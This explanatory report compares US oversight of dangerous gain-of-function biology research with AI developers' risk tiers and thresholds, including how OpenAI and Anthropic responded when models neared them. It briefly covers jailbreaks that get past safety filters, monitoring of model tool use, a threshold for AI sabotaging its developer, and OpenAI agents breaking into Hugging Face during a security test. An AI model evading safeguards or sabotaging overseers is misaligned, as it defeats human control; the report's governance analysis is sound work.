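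These documents go to the *independent third-party review body*, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence and defence agencies can give it information. It should send its recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". An agency can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, if the work's potential benefits exceed its risks and it is either critical to national security or needed in a declared public health or agricultural emergency.

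According to the policy's summary page, a "public-facing" body will review research impartially (U.S. government, 2026). Its independence is limited because the funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and its recommendation informs the agency's decision. The body must disclose its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations.

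If the agency funds the ferret study, the university's review entity checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan and the plan is still adequate. If the risk rises, the team should halt and tell the university and the agency, which decide whether to change the plan. If the work may have become DGOF research, for example because the virus has begun to spread between ferrets, the team must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report this can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government can treat one researcher's violation as the university's own, which gives the university a strong reason to watch its staff.

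### What was in place by December 2026

The policy is dated 20 July 2026, which puts the deadline for the review body at 18 October. The date for agency guidance is less clear because the policy contains two deadlines. Its opening section gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance suited to their own missions. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. These could be two separate documents, one on changes to each department's own procedures and one with instructions for universities, but the policy calls both "implementation guidance". NIH's notice mentions only the 120-day deadline.

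The difference affects researchers whose projects the agencies have paused, because the pause lasts until both the guidance and the review body exist. On the longer timetable, it could continue into January without any agency missing a deadline.

In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told institutions to watch for agency guidance. Its newest entry is dated 16 November, one day before the shorter deadline, so it does not show that NIH was late. The list does not mention whether the agencies had set up the review body. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to establish their review entities and begin annual training.

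Some universities already have such an entity because the older dual-use policies required one. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), written in January for those policies, makes the entity a subset of the university's biosafety committee that excludes the community members. Much the same people would therefore review ordinary biosafety proposals and the most dangerous ones. The July policy would still allow this arrangement, although it encourages universities to include local people.

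### What a 25% audit can catch

Most researchers will attest that their work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. The policy allows the review body to audit a random sample of up to 25% of these *negative attestations* each year. It sets no minimum, so a year with no audits would comply.

The chance of catching a false attestation is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an auditor recognises the problem. If the body audits the full 25%, it catches one in four false attestations when auditors recognise every one they audit, and one in eight when they recognise only half. The last column of the table shows the chance of catching a researcher at least once over five separate false attestations.

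| Audit rate | False attestations that auditors recognise | Chance of catching one | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All | 25% | 76% |
| 25% | Half | 12.5% | 49% |
| 5% | All | 5% | 23% |
| 5% | Half | 2.5% | 12% |

The audit would be better at showing that a problem exists than at stopping any particular project. Suppose agencies collect 10,000 negative attestations in a year and ten are false. An audit at the maximum rate would examine 2,500 files. If the auditors made no mistakes, they would probably find only two or three of the false attestations, but they would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one, which could prompt a wider search. Examining 2,500 files would be a heavy load for a panel that may need up to 90 days for each full review, so the actual audit rate may be well below the maximum.

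The guess that auditors would recognise a false statement half the time may be too high. An auditor who reads only the proposal sees the experiment as the researcher described it. And because "substantial risk" is undefined, some audits will end in a disagreement about judgement rather than proof of a false statement.

Whether the audit deters anyone also depends on the penalty. A 25% chance of a five-year funding ban means an average loss of 15 months of eligibility, and at a 5% audit rate that falls to three months. An honest researcher whose project is prohibited is certain to lose federal funding for it. Someone who cared only about money might therefore take the risk, although most scientists would also care about their reputation and the danger itself.

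The policy may catch more false attestations by requiring grant recipients to accept that, under the False Claims Act, their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That law lets the government seek triple damages from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by deception, and lets a private whistleblower bring the case and keep a share of the money recovered. Whistleblowers could catch violations that auditors miss, because a colleague in the laboratory knows what the team did, while an auditor usually has only the paperwork.

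### Licensing under the Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by HHS and the Department of Agriculture, has the strictest regular oversight of the systems described here. It is backed by law and applies regardless of who funds the work. The 2026 policy leaves its powers intact.

A laboratory that wants to hold a listed microbe or toxin must register first, and the registration lasts at most three years. Holding a listed agent without registration can lead to prison. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and staff who work with the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus, also go through continuing suitability checks. The laboratory needs approval before it transfers a listed agent to another site or does certain experiments, such as making the agent resistant to a useful drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. Inspectors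 can arrive without warning, and the laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately.

Under this system the government can inspect stored samples as well as paperwork, but inspectors still miss things. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax bacteria in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, had shipped as dead. Dugway was registered with the programme, but over more than a decade it had sent live samples to nearly 200 laboratories. Its radiation treatment, which everyone had assumed to work, had not reliably killed the bacteria.

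In 2017 Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, because both departments had registered laboratories of their own. The programme had also not formally assessed which activities were riskiest, so its inspectors might not have been concentrating on them. Some of this has probably improved since. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that HHS and other departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen research from the past decade.

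A microbe outside the programme's list needs no registration, even if an experiment might make it dangerous.

### Delay, inconsistency and self-classification

Ethics boards provide some of the best evidence on how consistently local committees apply a tiered system, because many boards sometimes review the same study. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues reported seeking approval at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs for one low-risk study, which they had designed to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required review by the full board, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

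Most of these errors were overcautious, which wasted time but endangered nobody. But twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. The study was harmless, and the boards had decades of written rules. University committees applying the 2026 definitions will have new rules and harder cases, so they may well disagree at least as much as these boards did.

When people who want the work approved classify it themselves, their errors are likely to lean towards the lower tier. US policy has relied heavily on this kind of self-classification. In May 2025, when NIH was preparing to suspend dangerous gain-of-function projects, it told every grant recipient to identify which of their own projects might qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Some self-classification is unavoidable because researchers know their experiments better than anyone.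 But they may lose funding for a project they report, and could probably keep it by staying quiet.

Funding agencies can have a similar conflict, since they have often already judged a project worth paying for. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) criticised the 2024 policy for leaving agencies such as NIH to decide which experiments needed tougher review. HHS's own record shows that the department accepted none of the four projects as proposed after review by the HHS panel set up in 2017, contrary to Reason's claim that the panel had let almost all the experiments it reviewed go ahead without changes. The panel was fairly strict, so the greater weakness was probably that it received so few projects.

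Under the 2026 policy, the review process still starts with the researcher's own description of the work, but funding agencies must look for risky projects that researchers failed to identify. The agencies must also share attestations with the review body and the White House budget office.

Outsiders have had little way to judge how well any of these reviewers perform. GAO found that HHS tells other federal officials how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens and how it is reducing the risks, but does not share this information more widely. GAO recommended that it do so, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The new review body's annual public report should help, but it will cover only the projects the body reviewed, so readers won't learn how many others should have been reviewed.

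### Whether to create a national authority

One remedy is to take the decision away from funding agencies. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to GAO, this independent board would review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research. It would have more power than the 2026 review body, which only makes recommendations. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service also lists independent federal review among the options for Congress, along with an outright ban and limits on where the work can happen.

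The main argument for such an authority is that it would reduce conflicts of interest, since a separate regulator would have fewer reasons to approve research than an agency that exists to fund it. A single authority could also judge similar proposals consistently, gain experience with cases that any one university rarely sees, and publish its reasoning for others to follow.

An authority with legal powers could also cover private laboratories. Under the 2026 policy, a university with federal life-science funding must report its privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF work each year, but the government merely encourages a company with no federal funding to follow equivalent procedures. The policy acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research would take new legislation. GAO has repeatedly recommended a single federal entity to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government and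 assess their combined risk, including the risk from privately funded work. Nobody had acted on that recommendation by December 2025. Without such an entity, reviewers can find each project acceptable without anyone assessing the combined risk.

Delay is the most obvious objection. 虎嗅网 reports that scientists already worry that the layers of review in the 2026 policy will hold up valuable research. A national authority could be slower still if it were short of staff. How much harm a delay does depends on how useful the research is, and the evidence on its usefulness is mixed. GAO's review of the literature found that gain-of-function work had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. A delay to routine work on antibiotics or antibodies would be harder to justify, so the authority would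 need a way to return such cases quickly.

Centralisation has other drawbacks. If a national authority misjudges a type of experiment, the mistake applies everywhere, whereas if one university committee does, others may still get it right. A change of government could abruptly alter the authority's standards. The authority would also know less than a local committee about whether a particular laboratory is well run. If its definitions were set by statute, they would be harder to update.

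Some of these objections apply less to an authority that handles only a small top tier and leaves routine work to local committees. A more serious problem is that an independent authority can judge only the proposals it receives. If researchers still decide which proposals to send, the authority could have the same problem as the HHS panel. It would therefore need to do some of the sorting itself, for instance by reading a random sample of proposals that researchers had classified as safe and inspecting some of the laboratories. The 2026 policy allows such sampling through its audit, and the Select Agent Program already inspects laboratories that work with the microbes on its list.

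## Where AI developers and laws draw the lines between tiers

Unlike a biosafety committee, which sorts experiments, an AI developer has to sort models by some property it can measure or at least judge. Companies and legislators have used three: *training compute* (the amount of arithmetic used to train the model), *capability* (what the model can do), and *expected harm* (how much damage it is likely to cause). Compute is the easiest to measure but the least closely related to danger. Risk tiers are supposed to track expected harm, but nobody can estimate it well. Most company thresholds therefore use capability.

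### Training compute

Three laws use training compute to decide which models or developers they cover. They count the individual arithmetic operations that computers perform during training.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, at which point the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | The European Commission can also designate a model below the line |
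| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later retraining | The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A revenue test like California's; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A developer running 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the American one in a little under four months.

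A compute threshold, like the list of 15 agents in the 2012 dual-use policy, is quick to check and leaves little room for disagreement. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can make reasonable predictions of a model's abilities from its compute, data and design before training begins. Early estimates matter because a developer has to protect the weights from theft during training, before anyone can test the finished model.

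Like the microbe list, a compute threshold misses some risks, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an illustration in which training methods become three times as efficient in a year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. It would fall below the American threshold but be just as dangerous.

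Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, or let it reason for longer before it answers. When OpenAI revised its safety rules in 2025, one reason it gave was that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Caputo and colleagues warn that compute is a poorer guide to specialised models, such as those built for biology. A small model trained on genetic data could fall below every legal threshold and still help someone design a pathogen.

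Compute may therefore be more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding its tier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, required a full set of dangerous-capability tests if a model's *effective compute*, which adjusts for more efficient training methods, was at least four times that of the last model to go through them. Six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model also triggered the tests.

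### Capability

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do or help a person do. Like the outcome tests in biology, it depends on results, so it can cover a small model as easily as a large one.

The main difficulty is finding out whether a model has crossed the line between tiers. A test shows only what the testers got the model to do, and someone with better methods may get it to do more. Caputo and colleagues therefore describe capability tests as lower bounds. They add that a model's abilities can be "jagged", so that it fails an easy test but succeeds at something harder and more dangerous.

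Developers handle some of this uncertainty by assuming the higher risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was well below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, says that OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. NIH's draft biosafety policy is similarly cautious about inserted genes.

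A second difficulty is that most thresholds depend on a phrase such as "significantly help", and reasonable people can disagree about what is significant. Numbers don't always solve this. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and one of its two tests for this is whether the rate of progress doubles. In the company's illustration, ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81, as much as two ordinary years.

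Anthropic revised even this definition twice in five months. In April 2026 it clarified that the definition meant twice the progress in AI abilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research but something else slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

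Finally, a capability threshold leaves out factors that affect how dangerous a model is. Two models with identical knowledge of pathogens fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one has strong filters and the other is free for anyone to download. The threshold also leaves out how many people want to carry out an attack and what else they would need. An expected-harm threshold is meant to include all of these factors.

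### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. If a model adds a 1% chance per year of an accident that would kill 200 people, its expected harm is two deaths per year.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator defines three tiers by the deaths a model is expected to add each year: low (fewer than 2), middle (at least 2 but fewer than 10) and high (10 or more). A new model can answer many questions about pathogens. Without safeguards, it would add a 0.2% chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The developer then adds a filter that cuts that chance by 95%.

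| Situation | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.2% | 10,000 | 20 | High |
| Filter cuts the probability by 95% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | Low |
| Attackers find a way round the filter, which now cuts it by only 70% | 0.06% | 10,000 | 6 | Middle |
| Someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter | 0.2% | 10,000 | 20 | High |
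| No filter, but earlier detection of outbreaks halves the deaths | 0.2% | 5,000 | 10 | High |

The filter moves the model from the high tier to the low one without changing the information stored in the model. A model can also change tier after release without being modified, because attackers have learned something new.

The calculation assumes that a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests also cuts the chance of an attack by 95%. That may not hold, because the people most able to carry out an attack may also be the best at getting past the filter, in which case the 5% of requests that get through would include most of the danger.

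The starting probability is even less certain. If 0.2% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the model with its filter would cause between 0.1 and 10 expected deaths a year, a range that covers all three tiers. The usual remedy is a *safety buffer*, a margin that keeps borderline cases out of the lower tier. But a buffer wide enough for a tenfold error would put this model in the high tier, where it would be without the filter.

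A single figure for expected harm can also be the same for risks that differ in important ways. A 20% chance of an attack that kills 100 people has the same expected harm as a 0.2% chance of one that kills 10,000. Many people would consider the second risk worse, since a large enough disaster could overwhelm hospitals and governments. Officials can instead set tiers using a grid of likelihood against severity, which lets them judge each combination separately.

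### The Oxford proposal

In June 2025, Caputo and colleagues proposed tiers based on expected harm, after the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They suggested dividing risks into something like "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance what a developer must do at each tier. The nuclear and aviation industries already estimate the likelihood and severity of harm.

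Their grid accounts for rare disasters. In one illustration, a fairly minor harm might be acceptable at a probability of 85% but not 95%, and a serious harm at 1% but not 5%. They did not propose actual cut-offs. They argued that the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept, and that AI companies currently decide this by default.

The memo's authors did not think that every risk could have a number. They suggested a sequence of methods:

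1. Where the data allow, estimate probability and severity. Cyberattacks are a good candidate because organisations already report them, and weak systems will probably suffer minor AI-assisted attacks before well-defended ones suffer major attacks.
2. Where numbers are not possible, write a set of harmful scenarios. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions of it define the lower ones.
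3. Where scenarios are not possible either, use capability thresholds.

The first method is hard to apply to biological weapons. There have been very few attacks, so there is little data for calculating a yearly probability, and a developer cannot survey the groups that might attempt one. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments should supply this information, since they are better placed to judge what malicious groups can do.

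A developer would classify each model several times. It would start with a forecast before training, check that forecast against tests during training, and test the model again after training and after adding safeguards. It would also reclassify a released model if the threat changed, for example if a dangerous new group emerged or someone published a new *jailbreak*, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Higher tiers would have larger safety buffers.

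The memo describes two ways to connect tiers to safeguards. With a *risk budget*, the developer can choose any mix of safeguards that brings the estimated risk below the limit. If two filters each cut the risk by a tenth, the developer can buy the cheaper one, which rewards companies for finding cheaper safeguards. Alternatively, a regulator can require particular safeguards at each tier whatever they cost, as the biosafety levels do with air locks and safety cabinets. Caputo and colleagues think this second approach may work better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

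The first method probably requires better evidence than developers now have. In the invented example above, a developer using a budget could claim that a filter reduces risk twentyfold, even though the starting figure might be wrong by a factor of ten. The proposal is still useful for showing what a capability threshold leaves out, and its authors expected capability tests to remain the starting point. They also thought that if attackers can remove or get round safeguards, an extremely capable model might belong in the "unacceptable" tier whatever safeguards the developer adds.

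### Company thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which makes this a good area for comparing them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a *High* level and a *Critical* level. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. It was still using the levels in September 2026, when it announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*).

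Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has *Critical Capability Levels* for severe risks and adds lower *Tracked Capability Levels* for significant ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has one threshold for known kinds of weapon and another for new kinds.

The table shortens the definitions. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

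| Threshold | What the model can do | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard, and safeguards against misuse at the same standard before outside release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use connected equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
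| Google: Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | Safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and internal approval before outside release; adequate security for the weights |
| Google: Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same steps plus a safety case, with a higher recommended level of security |
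| Anthropic: known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" set, which includes filters, vetting of trusted users, red-teaming and security controls |
| Anthropic: new weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon with catastrophic potential | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats |

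OpenAI and Anthropic draw their two lines in similar places. The lower line concerns beginners making a known weapon, and the upper line concerns skilled people making a new one. Anthropic describes the skilled people more specifically, as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities that, without AI help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. The weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

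Google separates its two levels by the amount of harm, not by the attacker's skill or the weapon's novelty. Both levels concern people with low to medium resources. Its Critical definition is the only one of the six that refers to expected harm, but it includes no figure for probability or deaths.

The same model could therefore be in different tiers at different companies. For example, a model that can guide a chemistry graduate through making enough of a known poison gas that it might kill a few dozen people would fit Google's Tracked level, because the harm is significant but probably not severe. It would also seem to fit the wording of OpenAI's High level, which refers to known chemical threats. But OpenAI could argue that the model falls short, because it says its framework is about *severe harm*, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars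 in economic losses. Anthropic's threshold probably would not apply, since a few dozen deaths is well below a catastrophe.

Companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines keep the threshold from rising with each generation of models. Otherwise, a developer could release a series of slightly better models without ever crossing it. The drawback is that a model can cross a threshold even when it adds little risk because an equally capable competitor is already on the market. The companies consider competitors separately, when they decide how to respond to a crossing.

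### What the lines stop

The six thresholds differ most in what happens after they are crossed. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, the company has to stop developing it until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is the nearest equivalent to the prohibited class in the 2026 biology policy, but OpenAI itself decides when development can resume.

For biological and chemical weapons, Google's levels mainly control access. Google requires its safeguards and risk assessment before outside release, but not before internal use or further development. It reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of misuse by employees. Containment depends on securing the model's weights. For the Critical level, Google recommends security somewhat above the second step of a five-step scale from RAND, a US research organisation. It considers this enough because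 the attackers who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it.

Anthropic separates its own plans, shown in the last column of the table above, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For new weapons, the industry recommendation is considerably stricter. It says developers should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing it, which would probably require security at about the fourth step of RAND's scale. Anthropic treats these recommendations as a guide but does not promise to follow them on its own, because it thinks one company's restraint would achieve little if others carried on.

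OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broadly agree that a model would be dangerous if it could help a well-funded team create a new pathogen, but they disagree about whether anyone should keep building it. OpenAI would have to stop development if the team counted as experts. Anthropic could continue with a broader version of the protections it already uses. Google, which has no separate threshold for new weapons, could also continue if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

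A single company can also have more than one standard. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets laws such as California's and the EU's (OpenAI (2026)). Its Tiers 2 and 3 have almost the same wording as High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*.

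OpenAI's examples of what a model can do in Tier 1, the bottom tier, include troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step instructions with specific settings. A model crosses the first important line, into Tier 2, when its help is similar to talking directly with an expert and lets a beginner succeed.

The companies do not all set thresholds for the same dangers. OpenAI sets them for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify for an OpenAI threshold, a danger must meet five conditions: there is a plausible route to severe harm, developers can measure the relevant ability, the harm is severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and the damage is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Google also has a threshold, which it calls exploratory, for large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Anthropic's table covers automated research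 and AI systems that might sabotage their developers, but it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

### AI Safety Levels and the biosafety analogy

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the most direct attempt to copy the biosafety levels, so their history is a good test of whether tiers like these work for AI.

In the first version, from September 2023, an ASL could refer either to a type of model or to the safeguards for it. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to sets of safeguards and used a separate list of *capability thresholds* to determine which set a model needed (Anthropic). This brought the system closer to the one in biology, where microbes and laboratories are graded separately because the right precautions depend on more than how hazardous the microbe is.

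By May 2025 the scale had the following steps, according to Anthropic:

- ASL-2 applied to all of Anthropic's models at the time. It included training the model to refuse harmful requests, and security able to stop most opportunistic thieves.
- ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the security had to protect the weights from attackers other than governments.
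- ASL-4 was for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced government's weapons programme. Its security standard would protect against theft by governments, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the details and said it would add them later.

Under Anthropic's policy, a threshold could call for ASL-3 security without the matching safeguards against misuse. One such threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic thought a model with that ability was more likely to cause harm by sabotaging the company than by helping a criminal. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

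Anthropic also gave up several of its original numbers. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger line, measured by the scale of training. A year later the company admitted that one set of tests had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence (Anthropic (2026)). It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The difficulty with buffers is a warning for the Oxford proposal, which relies on buffers that match the size of the measurement error and so requires knowing how large that error is.

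Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the protections on its existing models, but it no longer lists the controls that future levels will need. In its notes on the levels, Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" and says it prefers to focus on what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. Later versions of the old policy never included the ASL-4 details that the company had promised in 2025.

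The analogy seems to have worked only for models that already existed. When US agencies published their biosafety manual in 1984, laboratories had been handling dangerous microbes for decades, so the manual could describe precautions that people had tried. To write the rules for ASL-4, Anthropic would have had to choose defences before anyone had built such a model or seen the attacks they were meant to stop. Biologists have the same problem when they make something new, as the Asilomar scientists recognised.

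The change also brings AI closer to current practice in biology in one respect, since the biosafety manual relies on case-by-case risk assessment too. But biologists start their assessment from detailed descriptions of four levels, whereas AI developers have no such description for models beyond ASL-3.

### Whether an argument can be a threshold

One objection to the new approach is that an argument is harder to enforce than a list of requirements. An inspector can check whether two people must approve each request to use a model's weights, but whether a developer has made a "strong argument" that its model is safe is a matter of opinion. The developer's own staff write the argument, and they have more information than any outsider and a reason to reach a favourable conclusion. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment.

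*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the 2025 version of that framework. It finds the structure more sensible than the old one, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

A company can install every control on a list and still be unsafe, because attackers adapt to those controls. A list written too early can also require the wrong things, as NIH found when it relaxed most of its 1976 rules within a few years. Regulators in some industries, such as nuclear power, do enforce arguments, because they can refuse permission if a safety case fails to convince them. OpenAI wants to move in this direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says developers should produce structured safety documents before they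 continue any major run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

In those industries, a safety case is enforceable because someone outside the company can reject it. None of the three company policies gives an outsider that power. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. Outside experts must review the assessment only in limited cases, such as when it covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. A yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, and a board committee provides oversight. At Google, an internal governance body decides.

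Biology has the same weakness, since researchers classify their own experiments, but it has more checks, such as university committees that include people with no stake in the project. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are good enough.

Until someone has that authority, a mixture of lists and arguments is probably easier to enforce than arguments alone. Anthropic's current plan already sets a minimum for models that could help with known weapons. Anthropic promises that their filters will be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen what users type and what the model answers. An outsider with access to both systems could test this promise by trying the same attacks on each. Caputo and colleagues similarly suggest that a regulator might require protection of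 model weights regardless of cost, even if developers are free to choose their other safeguards.

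## What AI developers did when models reached a threshold

Nobody outside the companies can enforce these thresholds, so the best evidence of whether they matter is what a company does when its model approaches one. Anthropic had to decide how to respond in May 2025, and OpenAI did in August 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model, although its policy did not clearly require it to.

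### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested how well the model could advise beginners on making biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that the model did this more effectively than earlier models. Better advice doesn't prove that a beginner could make a weapon, but Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that a model was well below the threshold. It could not show this for Opus 4, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

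A safeguards report by Anthropic lists seven criteria for showing that a model meets the ASL-3 standard against misuse. The main defence was the company's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found jailbreaks. When someone found a new one, the company planned to generate many similar jailbreaks and train a new classifier on them. The report also includes early results from a trial of how much the model helped people who used a recently discovered jailbreak. Such a trial measures danger more directly than the share of requests that a filter blocks.

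Anthropic released the model with the safeguards already running, so the public saw no delay. It had first described ASL-3 in September 2023, which gave it 20 months to prepare.

The tier seems to have changed what Anthropic built. Anthropic said in its 2026 review of the policy that it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that the cost to the company was reasonable. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but other companies later adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons, so the safeguards were evidently practical. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Kaplan hoped for this kind of influence, arguing that the rest of the industry might follow if Anthropic could constrain itself without an economic loss.

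Still, this was an easy test of the policy. ASL-3 required filters and better security, and Anthropic had both ready in time, so it did not have to choose between following its policy and launching the model.

Anthropic also never found out whether the alarm was justified. Nine months later, it wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A large trial that the company had supported in a real laboratory gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that developers release stronger models before the results arrive.

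### Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. A model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

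*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for developing a Critical model. OpenAI had to write them while it was already building a model that might need them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
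| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |

The decision that OpenAI's Astra was safe enough to release came 25 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

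The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI later said it began the two-week pause in response to that incident, so it might have paused even without risk tiers.

Other changes are easier to trace to the threshold. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI said it had required its strictest security for all work on Astra and had extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Many tasks stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

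OpenAI continued smaller training runs and any Astra work that already met the new rules, although the framework's wording suggests a complete halt for a Critical model. In OpenAI's defence, for most of August it had been unable to rule out that Astra was Critical but had not yet concluded that it was.

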